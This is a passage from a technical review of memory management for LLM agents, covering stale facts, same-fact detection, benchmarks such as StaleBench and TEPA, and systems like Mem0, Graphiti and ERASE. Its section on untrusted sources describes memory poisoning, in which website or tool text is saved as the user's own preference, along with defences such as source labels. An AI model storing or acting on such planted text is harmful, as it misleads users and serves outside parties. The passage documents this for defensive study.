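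In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this tendency experience-following. They found it in an agent that answered questions about medical records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified network attacks. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, but the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

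The agents did best when they stored only their correct work. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

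When the medical agent stored everything, it had 24 times as many records as it started with, and it did worse. To check whether mistakes in the records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved episodes but replaced the old outputs with correct ones. Its results improved immediately. When the agent stored everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap between its results with the original outputs and with the corrected ones grew as it completed more tasks.

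The best filter requires the correct answer, which a deployed agent rarely has. A coding agent can run tests instead, and Maya's assistant could at least ask how the trip went. Relying on the language model's approval worked less well, and in the driving task the agent ended up performing worse than when it started.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues compared storing raw records of past tasks, storing lessons a model had drawn from those records, and storing both, using newer models. Their design, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records, writes new guidance for each task when that seems useful, and then discards the guidance. Across three benchmarks and three models, average success was 53.5% with records, 49.0% with lessons, 49.3% with both and 59.9% with Anti-Persistence.

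They also ran Anti-Persistence with a single change, storing the guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Model | Benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

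Stored guidance lowered every score, and lowered the weaker model's scores more. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that notes helped Claude with database questions, because Claude could check those notes against the correct solution after every question. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent learned whether it had succeeded but not which of its conclusions were right.

### A relevant skill at the wrong moment

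A skill can be correct and on topic but unsuitable for the present situation. If railway workers are on strike next Friday, plan-rail-trip is still the best match for Maya's request, but its steps assume that trains are running. Xia and colleagues note that searching by meaning often leads to this kind of mistake.

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, even carefully written skills lowered scores for some combinations of model and harness. To measure the harm from a bad skill, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for the same purpose, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect one. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is a single task, so it could easily be noise. The agent lost more by not having the correct skills,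 which raised its success rate by 17 percentage points.

To prevent this, GraSP checks a skill against the current state before running it. Each skill in the plan lists what must be true beforehand and what should be true afterwards. If a precondition fails, the harness can add a step that satisfies it, change the skill's inputs or substitute another skill. It can also skip a step whose result is already in place. For Maya, the harness would check whether trains run on Friday and, since they don't, look for a coach instead. The harness uses hard evidence when it is available, such as a success signal or a test it can run, and otherwise relies on a language model's judgment.

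With GPT-4.1 on one set of ALFWorld tasks, the average score was 58.6 without skills, 72.3 with skills in a plain list and 84.3 with GraSP. On a benchmark of shell commands, GraSP scored only 0.7 points higher than the plain list. Besides checking preconditions, GraSP orders skills and repairs failed plans, so the checks account for only part of these gains.

### Preferences out of place

Suppose Maya dislikes flying, but her parents don't. If she asks the assistant to book a trip to Lisbon for her parents, her preference is accurate but irrelevant. PSGM would still apply it because its user-fit score doesn't take the request into account. SkillFeed, which reads the profile and the request together, mostly avoids this mistake.

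Models also accept outdated assumptions in a user's question. Chao and colleagues tested this with requests such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan, in which the user claimed to cycle every day although the history implied that this was no longer true. On the simpler changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro challenged the outdated assumption in 30% of cases, although it recognised 92% of them when asked directly. GPT-5.4 challenged it in 2%. If Maya absent-mindedly asks for "a train home to Lyon", the assistant may book one without mentioning Porto.

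These results suggest that storing the new fact won't be enough if the user's wording points to the old one. They probably overstate the practical risk, since people seldom forget where they live, and a user who contradicts a memory is often right. They also don't show that having a memory makes a model more agreeable, because there was no comparison with a model that had none.

Two preferences can conflict even when both are current. Maya might want the cheapest hotel when she pays and a central one when her employer does. Storing the condition with each preference resolves this, but the harness first has to detect the conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) covers 541 cases in which memories conflict because of time, context or source. A detector that looked for opposing words found only 18.1% of the conflicts.

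### Text from untrusted sources

Suppose the assistant reads a hotel's website that recommends the hotel's own airport taxi, and the harness later saves "Maya prefers the hotel's airport taxi". The harness has then recorded an advertisement as Maya's preference, and the next search will return it looking just like something she said.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source without the user's authority, such as a tool or the assistant itself. Seven models then wrote memories from these conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some memories recorded a claim with more authority than its source justified. The exception, GPT-5.5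 with one set of instructions, saved none of the claims.

On average, the models saved 26.0% of the claims that the user hadn't made. They recorded about two-thirds of those, or 17.8% of the total, as more authoritative than they originally were. That rate ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models had to save the claim, telling them to record who said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it cut the rate from 55.8% to 9.9%.

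The stronger defence is to store each memory's source as a separate label and limit what each source can authorise. In Zhan and colleagues' system, a model picks out the message that best supports a memory, and a fixed rule labels the memory according to that message's sender. The agent can act on the user's statements, but it can use text from a tool only as background unless the user approves the action. With these labels, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, and success on legitimate tasks was essentially unchanged (39.7% and 40.0%).

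That is a very good result, but it assumes that an attacker can't change the store or the record of who sent each message. The rule is also too strict for some purposes. Maya's assistant should be able to rely on a railway timetable that comes from a tool, so a developer would need a separate label for approved tools.

A harness can also limit who may write to the store. It could let only Maya's own messages create or change facts about her, and keep website text in a separate section. Liang and colleagues describe defences at other stages, including cleaning sources before retrieval and blocking harmful responses as they occur.

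Stores that several agents share also need rules for conflicting writes. The usual practice is to keep the latest write. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead uses fixed rules and a record of where each claim came from. Wrong overwrites fell by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, but the system resolved fewer conflicts.

### How mistakes return as evidence

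All of these errors can grow if the agent stores its own work. Suppose an assistant retrieves one past record for each task and then stores the result. If the retrieved record contains a mistake, the assistant repeats it 80% of the time. Otherwise, it makes a new mistake 10% of the time. As the store grows, the share of wrong records settles where:

```
share wrong = 0.8 × share wrong + 0.1 × (1 − share wrong)
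```

The solution is one third, so an agent that would make mistakes on 10% of tasks by itself ends up making them on 33%. If a check removes 70% of the wrong records before they enter the store, and none of the right ones, the error rate settles at about 13%.

Retrieving before every decision speeds this up because the loop can complete within a single task. Suppose a search early in Maya's request returns the Lyon fact, and the assistant notes "Starting point: Lyon". The harness builds the next query from that note, so the Lyon fact matches even better. After ten decisions, the store might contain notes about Lyon's timetables, fares and connections, which look like independent evidence that Maya lives in Lyon even though they all come from one mistake.

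More retrievals also mean more chances to mislead the agent. If the bundle retrieved for each decision independently has a 1% chance of misleading the agent, the chance that it is misled at least once in 40 decisions is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. In practice, successive bundles are often similar, which lowers this risk, but a mistake at the third decision can still affect the remaining 37.

Deleting the original memory doesn't undo this. If the harness removes the Lyon fact in January, the notes that relied on it remain, and the model may infer the same address from them again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. To look for it, they flagged stored lessons whose retrieval was associated with lower success, then traced which later lessons came from tasks that had used them. In most of six settings, these later lessons were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage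 points. This pattern is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't prove it, because an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks. The same problem affects comparisons of GPT-6 Luna's returns with and without specific memories in Continual-ARC.

Anti-Persistence weakens the loop without ending it, because the stored records still include actions the agent took on bad advice. A harness can do more by recording, with each new memory, which older memories were in the context when it was written. If Maya then corrects her address, the harness can find every note that may depend on the old address.

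### Retrieving less, returning nothing, labelling and checking

Retrieving less text is easy and reduces distraction. On all 100 questions in the shorter history that Poikarayil and colleagues used, Qwen2.5's accuracy was 45% with up to 64 tokens of retrieved text and 32% with up to 512, although the current fact was always present. With a history five times as long, accuracy was 69% with the smaller limit and 58% with the larger one. But the smaller limit didn't solve the problem of obsolete facts. In the shorter history, the search still returned both the old and current versions of a fact, and Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 25.7% of the questions with a conflict. In Maya's case, limiting the search to one result could leave only the obsolete fact, Lyon.

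A harness can reasonably return no memories when none is a good match, or when the agent can easily get the information another way. Without a starting city, the assistant would have to ask Maya, which is better than planning a trip from Lyon. But a harness that too often returns nothing loses the benefits of memory, such as the extra steps that models completed with Mem0 in Waseem and colleagues' tests.

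Labels keep the information available and add few tokens. They are most useful when the harness also records how a conflict was resolved. In *MoM* (2026), two reports gave different locations for the same object, and a later check settled which was right. With a store that marked the fact as contested and then recorded the resolution, the model answered correctly 97.9% of the time after the check. With only the raw reports, it detected the conflict in 96.4% of cases but gave the right location after the check in only 57.1%.

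Checking retrieved memories before using them takes more work, but it can improve answers even when the search results stay the same. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) tested this on the same benchmark as the swap experiment. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.2% when it answered directly and 76.0% when it first listed every retrieved fact that matched the question and then chose the newest. When ordinary code made the final choice instead, the score rose to 78.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from making the list, although the direct version also generated text with a more random setting. On 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, the method had no advantage, with 26 correct answers compared with 29 for answering directly.

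Checking a skill once, when the harness stores it, isn't always enough, because a skill can pass the check and still be wrong for a later task. On WebShop, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new skill before storage, which raised the success rate of an agent that kept its lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved skills permanently to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

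How much an agent should check depends on what it is about to do. Maya's assistant can look up trains from Porto without asking her, because a wrong search does almost no harm. Before it buys a ticket, it should show her the departure city and date and wait for her to confirm them.

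## Replacing facts that have changed

Nothing in an embedding search favors the newer fact, Porto, over Lyon. The question "Where does Maya live?" fits both facts, since it includes her name and is about her home but mentions no city or date. Lyon scored higher in the earlier calculation only because its wording was closer to the question's. If Maya had said "I moved to Lyon" in January and "I live in Porto" in November, Porto would have come first.

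Each change to a fact makes an outdated version more likely to rank first. If Maya moves again, the store will hold two old addresses and one current one. If all three are about equally similar to the question, an old address will rank first about two times in three.

### Finding the old version and deciding what to do with it

To prevent this, the harness must first decide whether a new statement describes a fact already in the store, which is called same-fact detection. "Maya moved to Porto" updates "Maya lives in Lyon", although the two share only her name. "Maya's sister lives in Lyon" looks more like the old sentence but describes a different fact. If the new statement does update a stored fact, the harness must then decide whether to overwrite the old version, mark it invalid and keep it, or delete it.

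An ordinary database can usually tell when two entries record the same fact, because a customer's address sits in a field called "address". *MoM* points out that an agent has to work out from language what a statement is about, and the model doing this makes mistakes. If the harness overwrites the sister's address with "Maya moved to Porto" by mistake, that address is lost, but if it only marks the address invalid, a later check can restore it.

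*Uni-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that overwrites a record's text and embedding but keeps its ID, so links to the record still work. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store that gives each memory one permanent node and attaches every version to it separately, which keeps links working and also preserves the old text.

*MEMOIR* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure. The harness considers replacing a memory only if the old and new memories have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 and a simple word-based detector finds signs of a contradiction. A model then judges the pair under three differently worded prompts, and the harness retires the old memory if at least two verdicts are for replacement. This rule could easily miss Maya's move because neither of her statements contains a negation. The replacement step has passed small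 software tests but has not yet been tried at realistic scale.

### StaleBench: 892 facts that changed

Murshed's StaleBench, from November 2026, measures how well different methods find the current version of a fact. It uses 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for or who coached a club. Statements enter the store in date order. After the last one, there is one question about each fact, such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" Wikidata's dates determine the right answer. Murshed used 424 facts to tune the methods and 468 to test them.

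A search can fail by ranking an old version of a fact first (a stale result) or by ranking a different fact first (a miss). StaleBench also measures contamination, the share of questions for which the top five results contain both a current and an old version. Low contamination can be a bad sign, because a store that has lost the current version can't return both.

| Method | Current version first | Old version first | Contaminated top five | Statements kept |
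|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.0% | 59.2% | 99.1% | 995 |
| Embedding search | 46.4% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Embedding search with a recency bonus | 78.4% | 20.3% | 93.6% | 995 |
| Embedding search, top two re-sorted by date | 92.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Overwrite the most similar statement | 85.9% | 7.3% | 13.7% | 513 |
| Overwrite the statement with the same name | 97.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 467 |
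| Overwrite with perfect same-fact detection | 97.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 468 |

Plain embedding search ranked the current version of a fact first slightly less than half the time. This is about as good as guessing, since the facts had 2.1 versions on average.

Re-sorting the top two results by date takes two lines of code and doubles the share of correct first results. But it only changes the order, so the old version is still in the context for 97% of questions. It also works mainly for facts that changed once, because with three or more versions the current one may not be in the top two. For the 45 test facts with at least three versions, the current one came first only 53.3% of the time.

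Overwriting by similarity treats a new statement as an update if its cosine similarity to the nearest stored statement is at least 0.60. It removed most of the contamination, but 73 of the 995 incoming statements overwrote a different fact, and 26 facts were permanently lost from the store. Marking old versions invalid would have kept every fact but made the store about twice as large. When statements about the same fact were detected reliably, searches were equally accurate with either method.

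### When later statements use short names

Matching exact names looks almost perfect in that table because every statement uses the subject's full name. People usually shorten a name after the first mention, so Marcelo Ebrard becomes Ebrard. Murshed therefore repeated the test, shortening names in the later statements wherever possible.

| Method | Current first, full names | Current first, short names | Contaminated, short names |
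|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the most similar statement | 85.9% | 51.3% | 26.1% |
| Overwrite by exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% | 78.4% |
| Overwrite by approximate name | 96.8% | 71.4% | 3.2% |
| Match approximate names in the question only | 98.9% | 83.1% | 98.3% |
| Match approximate names in both | 98.9% | 83.1% | 3.4% |
| Match names in both, with a list of short forms | 99.4% | 91.2% | 2.4% |
| Overwrite with perfect same-fact detection | 97.9% | 82.7% | 0.0% |

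The performance of exact matching dropped sharply because it recognised only the introductory statement. It treated "Ebrard now occupies the office of..." as a new fact and left the old one in place.

Approximate matching compares names by the three-letter sequences they share. "Ebrard" has four (Ebr, bra, rar and ard), and "Marcelo Ebrard" has twelve, counting the space as a letter. The two names have twelve different sequences between them and share four, which gives a score of 0.33. The harness assigns a short name to the highest-scoring full name on its list if the score passes a threshold.

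The harness can match names when it writes a statement, when it reads a question, or both. Matching on writing removes old versions, which lowers contamination. But the only statement left about Ebrard may then contain just his surname, and an embedding search for "Marcelo Ebrard" can miss it, as happened for 16.7% of questions. Matching on reading links the question to the right person's statements without comparing embeddings, which cut misses to 4.5%, but by itself it leaves every old version in the store. Matching in both places gives both benefits and requires no extra data.

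These results depend on a good list of names. The list contained exactly the subjects in the test questions, and the questions always used full names. With a list of 2,995 names, matching in both places fell 19.7 points behind perfect same-fact detection. Nicknames are also a problem. "VR46" shares no three-letter sequence with "Valentino Rossi", so only a list of known aliases can connect them.

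Murshed also used a language model, GLM-4.6, to detect updates without a list. For each new statement, the model was given the four most similar stored ones and had to pick which, if any, described the same fact. The current version came first for 84.6% of questions with full names and 45.9% with short ones, worse than overwriting by similarity. The right statement was usually among the four, but the model often failed to match it to the new one. Murshed tested only one model with one prompt, so a better prompt might give much better results.

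StaleBench barely tests the hardest part of same-fact detection for Maya's assistant, which is distinguishing between facts about the same person. Its 468 test facts concern 467 different subjects, so matching the subject's name nearly always identifies the fact. Almost everything in the assistant's store is about Maya, so overwriting by name alone would replace her address with her favourite hotel. The assistant has to match the attribute, such as "home city", as well as the person.

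### Why the same first result can lead to different answers

In the version of the test with full names, Murshed then gave each method's top five results to two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, to answer the questions. Without any results, using only what they had learned in training, Qwen2.5-14B answered 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 24.4%.

| Method | Current version first | Contaminated | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, with years | GLM, with years |
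|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Top two re-sorted by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Match names in the question only | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Match names in both | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The last two methods returned the same first statement for all 468 questions, so a score based only on the first result would be the same for both. Yet without dates, Qwen's accuracy differed between them by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5. Only the other four results differed, and these included old versions when the harness matched names only in the question.

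Much of Qwen's difficulty came from the order of the memories. The harness listed the best match first, which put old versions closer to the question, and Qwen tended to answer with whichever version came last. In a separate test with one current and one old statement, Qwen answered 31.4% of questions correctly when the current statement came first and 85.0% when it came last. GLM scored 59.2% and 63.7% in the same two orders, so most of its loss in accuracy came from the contradiction itself.

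This is also why re-sorting by date made Qwen less accurate. It moved the current statement to the top of the list, further from the question. When Murshed reversed the re-sorted list, Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 70.3%. Reversing the list changed none of Qwen's answers when the store had only one version of each fact.

Showing the year beside each statement removed nearly all the loss and adds almost no overhead. If dates are reliable and the reader can use them, a developer may not need to remove old versions. But some memory systems don't return dates, and some readers can't use them, as Qwen2.5-7B's errors with numbered statements showed.

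### How four systems handle an update

Murshed also ran three existing memory systems and a reimplementation of a fourth on 150 of the facts. Qwen2.5-14B was the reader throughout and was given no dates. In the table, the model named beside LangMem or ERASE decided how to update that system's store. Qwen2.5-14B made those decisions for Mem0 and Graphiti.

| System | Current version first | Contaminated | Reader correct | Reader correct, short names |
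|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem, Qwen | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem, GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE, Qwen | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE, GLM-4.6 | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |
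| Embedding search | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes an update step that runs after each new fact is extracted. The harness finds the ten most similar memories and shows them to a model along with the fact. The model then chooses to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete one that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as a graph and marks outdated links as invalid.

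Release 0.1.118 works as described, but release 2.0.11 no longer makes this choice when it saves a conversation. It only adds memories, and it turned 329 statements into 857 memories. So a developer who installs the newer release because of the 2025 paper doesn't get the mechanism the paper describes.

The older release had a less obvious fault. When Qwen made the decisions, an update often attached the new statement's ID to a memory whose text still gave the old value. The current version came first for 91.3% of questions when judged by IDs, but for 57.3% when judged by the text of the memories. With GLM-4.6, updates rewrote the text, and both figures were 79.3%.

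That result required a different extraction prompt. Mem0's standard prompt is designed to extract facts about the user, so GLM-4.6 extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements about athletes and politicians. StaleBench may therefore underrate Mem0 for an assistant like Maya's, where nearly all the facts are about the user.

**Graphiti** is the open-source engine behind Zep, a commercial memory service. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues describe it in *Zep* (2025). It stores people, places and other entities as nodes, and facts as edges between them. A model compares each new edge with related ones. If two contradict each other and the periods when they hold overlap, Graphiti sets the old edge's end date to the new one's start date and keeps both.

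This worked well in StaleBench, where Graphiti marked 157 edges invalid, compared with 179 actual changes. But its default search doesn't use the marks. For 96 of the 150 questions, it ranked an invalid edge above a valid one, and its first result was correct less often than that of plain embedding search. Putting valid edges first, with no other change, raised the reader's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%.

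Zep's *Searching the Graph* describes the default search as a combination of embedding similarity and BM25. The library has a filter for valid facts, which developers should turn on for questions about the present. Another remedy is to print a date range beside each fact, as the sample code in Zep's *how to get most relevant facts for an arbitrary query* does. StaleBench didn't test that format, but showing years helped the same reader a great deal in the main experiment.

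**LangMem** is a library from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. A model reads each statement alongside similar memories and returns a list of memories to insert or rewrite. Deletion is off by default. With Qwen, the library mostly replaced old values in place.

GLM-4.6 instead wrote career histories. One memory about Valentino Rossi listed his teams from Honda in 2000 to Petronas Yamaha in 2021. For 72.0% of questions, the top memory named both the current value and an old one, and the reader often chose wrongly. Keeping a history is a reasonable way to handle a changed fact, and a reader told to use the latest entry might have done better. But a quarter of the top memories mentioned years after 2020, although the statements ended that year. GLM-4.6 had added information from its training. In a private store, this would mix the user's information with the model's own.

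*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed **ERASE**, a method that edits the stored facts a new document affects. When a document arrives, the harness retrieves the facts most similar to it. A model decides whether the document supports each fact, leaves it unaffected or makes it false, then tries to rewrite the false facts to make them true again. ERASE also keeps a history of when each fact was true or false. In the original tests, it beat ordinary retrieval by 6 to 13 points on news and on directly stated changes in conversations.

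It had no clear advantage when a change was only implied. For example, if Bob changes jobs, Jane may no longer be his colleague, even if nobody says so. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), such an outdated conclusion left in memory lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 90.7%, even after the fact behind it had been corrected.

Murshed's version of ERASE gave the best result of the four systems, with the reader answering 98.0% of questions correctly when GLM-4.6 made the edits. When Qwen made them, it checked the five facts nearest to each new statement and sometimes deleted facts about people the statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the test questions, no version of the fact appeared in the results. The original ERASE would probably have limited these losses, because it keeps a history and marks facts false instead of deleting them.

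Short names cause problems for ERASE too. If a new statement contains only "Ebrard", the old statement about Marcelo Ebrard may not be among the five given to the model, so the model can't correct it.

With only 150 facts and one reader, small differences between these systems mean little. The faults are more informative than the ranking, and a developer can easily check for each one by storing two conflicting statements, asking a question, and looking at what the search returns.

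### When a fact was true and when the store learned it

Graphiti keeps two kinds of time for every fact. Suppose Maya moved on 1 November but told the assistant on 6 November. In the terms that Zep uses, the store would hold:

| Fact | valid_at | invalid_at | created_at | expired_at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya lives in Lyon | unknown | 1 November | 14 January | 6 November |
| Maya lives in Porto | 1 November | – | 6 November | – |

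The valid_at and invalid_at columns record when the fact was true in the world. The other two record when the store added the fact and when it marked the fact invalid. Database researchers call the first pair valid time and the second pair transaction time, and the 2011 SQL standard supports both.

The two times are useful for different questions. If Maya asks where she was living on 3 November, the answer is Porto. A developer might ask why the assistant searched for trains from Lyon that day, which it did because the store listed Lyon as her address until 6 November. With only one date per fact, the developer might conclude that the assistant had ignored the Porto fact.

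*ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that sets the old fact's end date to the time it recorded the new one. The record would then show Maya living in Lyon until 6 November, which hardly matters. But if she didn't mention the move until February, the end date would be three months late.

An end date can also be in the future. If the harness had stored the October end date of Maya's contract in January, it could have asked for her address in November without waiting for her to mention the move.

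### Statements that arrive late

Statements don't always arrive in the order they became true. Suppose in December the harness imports Maya's old emails, including one from March about her flat in Lyon. A harness that always keeps the statement it received last would replace Porto with Lyon.

Murshed simulated this by making the newest version of some facts arrive before the version it replaced. When this happened to 10% of facts, overwriting by exact name put the current version first for 87.5% of questions, down from 97.2%. The score fell to 72.9% when 25% of facts were affected and to 48.6% when half were. Contamination stayed at zero throughout, so when the method failed, the reader got a wrong answer with nothing to contradict it. Marking facts invalid in order of arrival fails in the same way, although the correct version stays in the store.

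Overwriting only when the new statement has a later date solved the problem completely, but it depends on the dates being right. When Murshed shuffled the dates and left the arrival order alone, its score fell to 48.8%, while overwriting by arrival order was unaffected. The two orders normally agree in live conversations, but for imported documents the document's date is usually the better guide.

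Rasmussen and colleagues write that Graphiti consistently favours newly recorded information when deciding which fact to invalidate. That could be a weakness with imported emails, but StaleBench tested late statements only on its own methods, not on Graphiti.

### TEPA: changes that nobody announces

Maya can tell the assistant that she has moved, but a railway may change its booking system without notice. The assistant then has to learn from failures that its memory is out of date. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested a way to do this in *TEPA* (August 2026).

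TEPA stores each memory as a key and a value. The key says what the memory is about, such as "buying a Portuguese rail ticket", and the value says what to do, such as "use website A". It also counts the outcomes that support the value (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and estimates how likely the value is to be valid:

```
estimate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)
```

TEPA revokes a memory if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if the memory's recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. It moves revoked memories to an archive that ordinary searches don't use and leaves memories with other keys unchanged.

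The recent success rate matters most for memories with a long record. If website A has worked ten times, the estimate falls below 0.3 only after 25 failures (11 / 37 = 0.297). But if the recent rate covers the last three attempts, two failures lower that rate to 0.33, and TEPA revokes the memory.

The main test had four phases of 40 tasks each. Partway through, a hidden rule changed which tool worked, and the task description did not indicate the change. One version simulated the tools, and another ran real software on data files. The table shows success rates after a full reversal, averaged over 50 runs.

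| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Append-only (keep everything) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Last-write-wins | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Clear the memory after failures | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Append-only memory was worse than none because the old memories kept pointing to a tool that no longer worked.

Last-write-wins keeps only the newest value for each key, but it didn't adapt in this test because it saved only successes. The agent followed its old memory and used the old tool, which failed, so the agent had nothing to save and used the same memory again on the next task. An agent with no memory tried other tools. TEPA avoided this problem because it counted failures as evidence. When Zhou and colleagues switched off revocation, TEPA's success rate dropped to 21.1%.

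Last-write-wins can still work well for facts that people state outright. On a set of questions from MemoryAgentBench where the new fact appears in the text, last-write-wins and TEPA both scored 89.0%, while append-only memory scored 58.3%. The simpler rule is enough for Maya's address, but the assistant also needs to record failures for the railway's website.

In the tool tests, a fixed program followed whatever the memory recommended, with no language model involved. TEPA's 95% means that it failed about two of 40 tasks before it adapted. The experiment therefore shows that the rule works as designed, but not how much it would help a real agent. A capable model might try another website after two failures even if its memory still recommended the first.

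In a test on changing user preferences, append-only memory scored 13.8% after the preferences were reversed, compared with 83.7% for no memory and 87.2% for a version of TEPA that tries out new memories before using them. Over the whole test, the TEPA version's score did not differ significantly from that of no memory. It avoided the harm done by old preferences, but the stored preferences added little.

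TEPA also needs correct keys. In the simulated test, its success rate fell to 88.6% when 10% of the keys were wrong and to 77.7% when 20% were. It did badly on harder questions from MemoryAgentBench, scoring 0% with the longest histories, compared with 35.0% for append-only memory. That comparison used at most 100 questions.

### Values that return and facts with conditions

Suppose Maya moves back to Lyon in March. If the harness marks old facts invalid and keeps them, it may find "Maya lives in Lyon" in the store, conclude that it has nothing to add, and leave Porto as the current address. To avoid this, same-fact detection has to check whether the matching memory is still valid. A single pair of start and end dates isn't enough either, because Maya has now lived in Lyon twice. The harness can create a second Lyon record with its own dates, or keep a history like the one in ERASE:

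```
Maya lives in Lyon: true (January), false (November), true (March)
```

TEPA also allows for values that return, and the last phase of its main test brings back the original rule. A revoked memory stays in the archive, and new successes can reactivate it. A new candidate needs three successes and an estimate of at least 0.6. Three successes without a failure give an estimate of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, which is enough.

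Other statements only seem to replace a stored fact. If Maya says "I'm in Lisbon until Friday", her home is still in Porto. Likewise, her preference for central hotels when her employer pays doesn't replace her preference for cheap ones. Including the condition in the key keeps such memories apart. In the preference test, Zhou and colleagues used keys that combined the type of preference with the context it applied to. Maya's assistant could use the keys "hotel, paid by employer" and "hotel, paid by Maya".

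A prompt can also discourage needless replacement. In *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with their users, the prompt tells the model to delete as little as possible and to keep conditions and exceptions that still hold. The model may delete a memory if new information explicitly supersedes, corrects or contradicts it, or if the user has asked the model to forget it. When a statement is ambiguous, such as "I've found a flat in Madrid", the harness can do as MoM does and keep both possibilities, marked as unresolved, until Maya confirms whether she is moving.

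Some facts have several correct values at once. Maya might have both a French and a Portuguese passport, and overwriting one with the other could lead the assistant to give her wrong advice about visas. Murshed measured the effect of overwriting on a larger set of 2,904 facts, most of which had several valid values at some point. When the system could perfectly detect which entries were about the same fact, overwriting put a current value first for 95.5% of questions, but the top five results contained only 89.0% of the values that were still valid. Embedding search with a recency bonus, which kept everything, put a current value first for 69.9% of questions but found 94.0% of the valid values. A harness should therefore store passports as a list and let a new home address replace the old one.

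## Merging, forgetting and correcting what was inferred

Suppose the assistant had used Maya's Lyon address to write another memory, "Maya prefers the Lyon airport", for the rare trips she can't make by train. When the harness changes her address to Porto, the inferred memory stays in the store. Same-fact detection doesn't link it to her move because it records a preference, not an address. The next time Maya has to fly, the assistant may book a flight from the wrong country.

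### The cost of an outdated conclusion

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, from November 2026, measures the harm in a controlled setting. A supply-chain assistant receives 24 facts about invented companies, such as whether a port is open. Six are wrong, and the software corrects each 20 steps after it arrives. In the meantime, a model answers yes-or-no questions from the facts and stores its answers, some of which depend on the errors.

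The drop in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 0.996 with the outdated conclusion removed to 0.907 with it left in, was measured on 462 queries asked after the corrections. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 0.991, so the conclusion's content lowered accuracy rather than the extra text.

The loss was larger on public questions that take several lookups, such as finding the airport that serves the city where someone lives. The agent stored the intermediate answer (the city). In the 38 cases where an update made that answer wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 55.3%, compared with 92.1% when it had never stored intermediate answers. In the 24 cases where the stored answer was still right, keeping it made no difference to Luna's score.

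### Which conclusions need repair

A harness that records which memories each conclusion came from can find every conclusion that depends on a changed fact, withdraw it, and have the model work it out again from the current facts.

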